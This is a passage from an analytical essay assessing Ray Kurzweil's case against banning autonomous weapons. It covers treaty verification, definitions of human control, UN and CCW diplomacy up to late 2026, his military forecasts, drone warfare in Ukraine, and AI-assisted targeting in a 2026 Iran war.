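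The campaign's best reply is probably to keep the ban narrow. The letter covers only offensive weapons, and Stop Killer Robots wants to forbid autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Under such rules, a defender could still let software destroy missiles, drones and driverless vehicles at machine speed. That would cover the contingent of war machines in Kurzweil's example, but not the soldiers that a real invasion would also include. Engineers could also adapt a system that hunts vehicles to hunt people.

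### Can anyone verify it?

An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval. An army could use a version with the approval step in peacetime and load one without it when a war starts. Governments would also be very reluctant to show their targeting software to rivals, who could look for ways to fool it.

The chemical weapons ban has the best verification of the letter's precedents. Its inspectors visit declared plants, where forbidden work leaves evidence such as tanks, ingredients and residues. The biological convention and the laser protocol have no inspection system. Governments are evidently willing to sign bans they can't verify, but the Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a member can hide under such a ban.

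The chemical ban also suggests an answer to Kurzweil's point about dual use. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it was also used as a weapon in the First World War. The convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a waterworks may store chlorine but an army may not put it in shells. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise forbid attacks that no person has decided on and leave the drone and its vision software legal. Kurzweil's hospital example is an easy case for such a law, because deliberately bombing a working hospital is already a war crime, whether a person or software flies the drone. But compliance with even a clear rule about purpose is hard to check when a few lines of code determine that purpose.

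One partial solution is to make weapons keep a tamper-resistant record of every attack and who approved it. Investigators could ask for the record after a suspicious strike, and a government's refusal to hand it over would itself be informative. Some violations might also be visible from the pattern of attacks. If jamming cut a thousand drones off from their operators and each still hit a different moving target within a minute, people can't have chosen those targets one by one. Such evidence would arrive only after the attack, so it could support sanctions or prosecutions but would not reassure a government that fears a surprise attack.

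### Can a treaty define human control?

Kurzweil chose a very hard example, in which a government under nuclear attack might have minutes to deal with hundreds of warheads and nobody could approve each interception. The border of human control is hazy, but some cases fall clearly on one side of it. The Predator crew has control, while a commander who releases a swarm over a city for a week with orders to kill armed men does not. The law of war already relies on judgments of degree, for instance when it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

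Kurzweil is right, though, that a phrase like "meaningful human control" settles little by itself, because each government can interpret it to fit the weapons it already has. Limits that an outsider can measure would be easier to enforce, and the Red Cross recommends some, on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. Kurzweil's imagined order to a swarm, "Take that hill", could then be legal only with conditions. The swarm might be allowed to attack only armored vehicles, inside two square kilometers, for one hour, and have to stop after ten strikes until an officer had reviewed them. The commander might still give little thought to each target, but these conditions would limit the damage a mistake could do before somebody noticed it.

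The argument about brain-computer interfaces depends on Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s. Even if the forecast is correct, a treaty could be useful before then. It could also hold the commander responsible for a decision wherever the thinking took place, much as the law does now when an officer relies on a computer's calculations.

Kurzweil's alternative, safe and aligned AI, does not fully address weapons. A weapon that kills exactly the people its army wants dead is aligned with that army, but those people are part of humanity too. Someone still has to decide whom it may kill, and the campaign wants to reserve that decision for people.

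### Where governments stood in late 2026

Kurzweil wrote that, as of 2024, all the major military powers except China had declined to endorse the campaign. He added that China supported a ban on the use of autonomous weapons but not on their development, probably for strategic reasons. The Future of Life Institute lists 30 countries that had endorsed the call for a ban around 2018, including China but not the United States, Russia, Britain, France, India or Israel. Kurzweil was largely right, although the list also includes Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies.

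Votes at the United Nations give a more mixed picture. In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. China's abstention on such a mild text fits Kurzweil's doubts about its motives.

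Whether the campaign lacks "major traction" depends on whose support one counts. The full UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, on 1 December 2025. The committee's version, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to "non-State actors", all of which the 2015 letter had raised. Support was about the same in the latest vote, in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

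States debated a binding treaty at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block an agreement. In October, 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, lists France and Germany among them. France's support shows that the major powers are no longer as united as Kurzweil's account suggests, although calling for negotiations is weaker than endorsing a complete ban.

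About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. His account is very specific but not neutral, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", and during the night it became an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained the word "negotiate". Russia objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced it and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

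The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The outcome supports Kurzweil's prediction that leading military powers will resist a ban. It doesn't show that most governments share his reasons, because the consensus rule lets a few states override the rest.

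Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution gives them a possible starting point. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), it set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time. A treaty negotiated this way could be stricter because Russia and the United States could not veto it, but they would probably not join, and its members would then face the problem that Kurzweil describes.

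According to Bot Mutiny, U.S. policy is to let each country impose its own controls in line with the law of war. The Pentagon has its own working group on autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not prohibit autonomous weapons or specify what level is appropriate.

The United States and China reached a separate understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover conventional weapons, so it would not stop either country from building swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets.

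## How his forecasts about weapons and casualties have fared

Kurzweil's case against banning autonomous weapons rests partly on his forecasts, because an army would lose little by giving up such weapons if they never became decisive. He gave dates for several of his forecasts, and most of those dates have passed. Small armed drones came to dominate a major war, but about fifteen years later than he predicted, and people still flew most of them in 2025.

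The forecasts for 2009 in the table come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Kurzweil graded them himself in 2010.

| Forecast | Made | Due | His grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security is the Pentagon's primary focus | 1999 | 2009 | Essentially correct | A priority, but not the main one |
| People are generally far from the battle | 1999 | 2009 | Essentially correct | True of drone crews, false of most ground troops |
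| Intelligent uncrewed aircraft dominate war | 1999 | 2009 | Correct | False in 2009; largely true in Ukraine by 2025, but with human pilots |
| Many flying weapons are the size of small birds or smaller | 1999 | 2009 | Essentially correct | False in 2009 |
| Wars between nations are rare | 1999 | 2009 | Correct | True in 2009 |
| Many weapons are fully autonomous | 2002 | 2012 | None | False |
| Smart dust carries out offensive missions | 2005 | 2015 | None | False |
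| A commander gives a swarm only a general order | 2005 | 2025 | None | Small groups of drones attack targets that people choose |

### Kurzweil's grades and his critics

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and graded 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He graded all seven of his forecasts about war correct or essentially correct, compared with 86 percent of the full set. The table omits two of the seven, that the United States would remain the dominant military power and that bioengineered weapons would be the greatest threat to national security. He did not grade his 1993 column on war, although he ended the review with links to columns on electronic books from the same series.

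Kurzweil's evidence often doesn't support the grades he gives his own forecasts. To show that people were far from the battle, he wrote that American tanks are typically "tens or hundreds of miles away from their targets", but the Abrams tank's gun has a range of about two and a half miles. More than 300 American troops died in Afghanistan in 2009, many from roadside bombs.

Kurzweil supported the claim that uncrewed aircraft dominated war by citing the growth of the American fleet from 167 drones to about 5,500. Only 223 of these, about 4 percent, were Predators and Reapers, the large drones that could carry missiles. Most of the others were small camera planes. He also wrote that uncrewed aircraft would "soon" outnumber crewed ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they already dominated.

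As an example of a bird-sized weapon in American service, he named only the Raven, an unarmed camera plane with a wingspan of four and a half feet. His better examples, a flying device under 15 centimeters long and a small munition called the Switchblade, were still in development. He defended the grade by pointing out that he had predicted "many" such weapons, not "most".

The science journalist John Rennie had already objected to this kind of defense. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he argued that most of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His main example was Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction was wrong if it meant that computers would literally vanish, but if it meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of their work, that was already happening in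 2005.

Kurzweil had told an earlier critic that reviews of his forecasts should be free of bias and "myopic interpretations" of his words. That is fair, because a hostile reader can make almost any forecast look silly by taking it literally. But a forecaster who decides afterward how loosely to read his own predictions will nearly always score well.

Other graders were much less generous. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers graded the 1999 book's forecasts, which Armstrong had divided into 172 predictions. They judged 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group's figures were 30 and 57 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

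Even these scores are hard to interpret. One volunteer complained that Kurzweil earned a separate point for saying local roads would still be conventional, even though his forecast of intelligent highways was false. Armstrong thought 30 percent was much better than chance, but nobody has worked out how often an ordinary well-informed person would have been right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the 1999 forecasts as one of five case studies.

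In his 2002 interview for Wired, Kurzweil predicted many fully autonomous weapons within a decade. That April, Dao and Revkin (2002) had written in *Machines Are Filling In for Troops*, a New York Times article, that machines would be able to do many of the most dangerous military jobs within the same period. The newspaper's forecast held up well. The military analyst Peter Singer, interviewed for The Atlantic's *The Future of Weapons* (2012), said that American forces had gone into Afghanistan with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and by 2012 had more than 7,000 drones and 12,000 ground robots.

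Kurzweil's more distinctive prediction, that many weapons would be fully autonomous, was wrong. People steered the armed drones, and the ground robots mostly inspected and disarmed bombs. The few weapons that could attack without a further human decision predated his forecast. They included naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles and the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them.

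### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine comes much closer to what Kurzweil described. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told The New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Both figures are rough. Drones often finish off vehicles that a mine or shell has already stopped, so the equipment share depends on which weapon is credited with the loss.

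The typical weapon is a small quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars and carries an explosive charge. A pilot wearing goggles that show its camera view steers it remotely into a soldier or vehicle, which usually takes the pilot's full attention. The pilots often work within a few miles of the front, and infantry still hold the trenches. Kurzweil's forecast about drones has largely come true in this war, but his forecast that people would be far from the battle has not.

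Jamming has pushed both armies partly toward autonomy, but they also found a much simpler solution. Many drones now unroll a thin fiber-optic cable behind them. An enemy can't jam the cable, so the pilot keeps control until the drone hits.

The other solution is software that guides the drone over the last few hundred meters. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone follows it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the number of drones needed per hit from about seven to fewer than two. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to automate the end of the flight, though a person still chooses the target.

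In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself. It would count as an autonomous weapon if it works as described. Such drones were still a small part of the war.

Swarms also appeared just before Kurzweil's deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred attacks. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and the largest had eight. Soldiers chose the target and authorized the attack, and the drones' software determined which drones would strike and when.

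The drones settle some tactical details among themselves, which is a modest version of the order Kurzweil imagined in his interview with Ball. But "Take that hill" would also require them to find the defenders, tell them apart from anyone else on the hill, and decide whom to attack. Eight drones bombing a position that someone has already chosen are far from that, although this forecast was closer than the one about smart dust.

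### What became of FCS and smart dust

Future Combat Systems, Kurzweil's main example of the new kind of army, never produced the brigades he described. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel its crewed vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the program that year after spending about $18 billion. The Army kept some of the sensors, drones and robots in a smaller program but soon dropped most of them too.

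The Army had counted on information to make up for thin armor, but in Iraq and Afghanistan the main threat was often a bomb buried in the road, with no enemy in sight. Gates argued that the design did not reflect this experience. The network also had problems because it relied on new radios from separate programs that fell behind schedule.

Kurzweil had seen part of the risk, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* that military projects usually took more than a decade to go from research to deployment and that many weapons were already obsolete when they reached the field. He hoped that computer simulation would shorten the process. Simulation can speed up the design of a vehicle, but it doesn't guarantee that Congress will fund the vehicle or that a dozen contractors will finish their parts on time.

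Smart dust had a more promising start. In 2001, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, dropped a few small sensors from a drone at a Marine base in California and used them to track passing vehicles. Kristofer Pister, who led the work, later founded a company that sold wireless sensors for factories and pipelines, but these were much larger than dust. No army is known to have used smart dust in an attack by 2015.

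Limited power explains a lot of this delay. A device one-tenth as long, wide and tall has only a thousandth of the space for a battery. A battery of one cubic millimeter stores roughly one joule, which a radio drawing a thousandth of a watt would use up in about 17 minutes. If the device stayed idle most of the time and averaged a millionth of a watt, it could last about 12 days, but it would gather little data. Kurzweil expected the dust to draw power from its surroundings as well, but a speck under a leaf can't collect much.

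The same problem limits what dust could do as a weapon. A cubic millimeter of TNT releases about seven joules, while a pistol bullet carries around 500. A tiny machine might conceivably deliver a poison or guide a larger weapon to its target, but it can't do much damage with an explosive, however fast its processor is.

Batteries improve by something like 5 percent a year, or about 60 percent over a decade, while computing that doubles every year improves a thousandfold. Kurzweil's mistake was to predict when a whole weapon would arrive based on the progress of its electronics. The failure of smart dust doesn't refute his law of accelerating returns, because the law doesn't cover batteries.

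Procurement is a less complete explanation. It accounts for some of FCS's problems, but Ukraine shows that an army can buy quickly when it has to. By its government's count, Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, mostly from cheap parts like those in hobby aircraft. This supports Kurzweil's view that a weapon made largely of mass-market electronics can improve and spread fast. A hand-sized drone also has room for a battery that lasts twenty minutes, often long enough to reach a trench.

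Full autonomy took so long because the Predator lacked software that could reliably recognize a target, and because commanders had legal and practical reasons to keep people in charge. Power and procurement don't explain the delay, since the Predator had enough fuel to stay in the air for a day and the Air Force had already bought it. Recognition software is an information technology, so Kurzweil can't blame the missed 2012 date on slower progress in other fields.

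### Do smarter weapons mean fewer deaths?

Kurzweil's main evidence that precise weapons save lives is the number of casualties in successive wars. He charts them in *The Singularity Is Near* and adds that the trend is "similar for collateral casualties", so the chart seems to count soldiers. The book's only figure for civilians is about fifty million deaths in the Second World War, with no later figure for comparison. In his interview with Ball, he counted only American deaths and said casualties before Vietnam were "much higher".

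The American figures don't show a steady decline. Skeptic Ink's *Chart of the Week* (2014), which reproduces a table from Wikipedia, gives 405,399 deaths for the Second World War, 36,516 for Korea and 58,151 for the later war in Vietnam. The Philippine–American War, which began in 1899, killed 4,196 Americans, fewer than the 6,717 who had died in the "war on terror" by 2014. The size and length of a war clearly matter a great deal, whatever weapons the army has.

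Medical care also affects how many soldiers die. The surgeon Atul Gawande calculated in 2004 that about 24 percent of wounded American soldiers died in Vietnam, compared with about 10 percent in Iraq and Afghanistan. That drop would have cut deaths by more than half even if just as many soldiers had been wounded.

The 1991 Gulf War is also weaker evidence than Kurzweil suggested in 1993, when he credited accurate weapons with sparing Iraqi civilians. Only about 8 percent of the munitions American aircraft dropped were guided. Guided munitions probably saved lives in Baghdad, but much of the bombing hit troops in the desert, where few civilians lived.

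Global figures avoid one of these problems because they count both sides. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records deaths of soldiers and civilians in fighting that involves at least one government. It recorded fewer than 20,000 such deaths in 2005, when Kurzweil's book appeared, and about 129,000 in 2024. It counted 61 such conflicts in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. Deaths in 2024 were still far below those in an average year of the Second World War, as Kurzweil could point out, but most of the decline came when that war ended, decades before precise weapons were common.

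The Uppsala figures can't show that precision makes war deadlier either. They rose largely because of the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Gaza, which had political causes. The figures also leave out deaths from hunger or disease caused by war, and deaths that nobody reports. A better test would compare similar attacks on similar targets with and without precise weapons, and count everyone who died.

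Such a test would still miss that precision can lead an army to attack targets it would once have left alone. Suppose an unguided attack on a target in a town kills five civilians on average and a guided one kills one. If the commander then approves ten guided attacks instead of one unguided attack, civilian deaths rise from five to ten.

Precise weapons can also help an army attack civilians deliberately. United Nations human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, and 27 percent of civilian deaths. Their pilots could usually see whom they were about to hit. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around the city of Kherson were crimes against humanity.

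### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, AI helped choose the targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a system made by the American software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Many people can check targets at once, and planners may have prepared some of them long before, so the rate doesn't prove that nobody checked them carefully. But with that many targets, even a 1 percent error rate would mean at least ten mistaken attacks in a day.

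One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir disputes the claim about AI and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

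If the officials are right about the intelligence, a more accurate missile would have been more likely to hit the school. Kurzweil's argument concerns weapons that miss their targets, but here the error seems to have come earlier, when a person or a program put the building on a target list. Better software might have caught the error, for example by comparing the old record with recent pictures of children in the yard, but faster software that relied on the same record would have made the error easier to overlook.

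If people make the final decision, as Amodei says, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and the Minab strike is weak evidence about what fully autonomous weapons would do. The strike also shows that a formal human decision may not prevent a terrible mistake. A single strike cannot show whether AI made the whole campaign more or less deadly. Determining that would require a count of civilian deaths across all the strikes and an estimate of how many targets the military would have attacked without the software.
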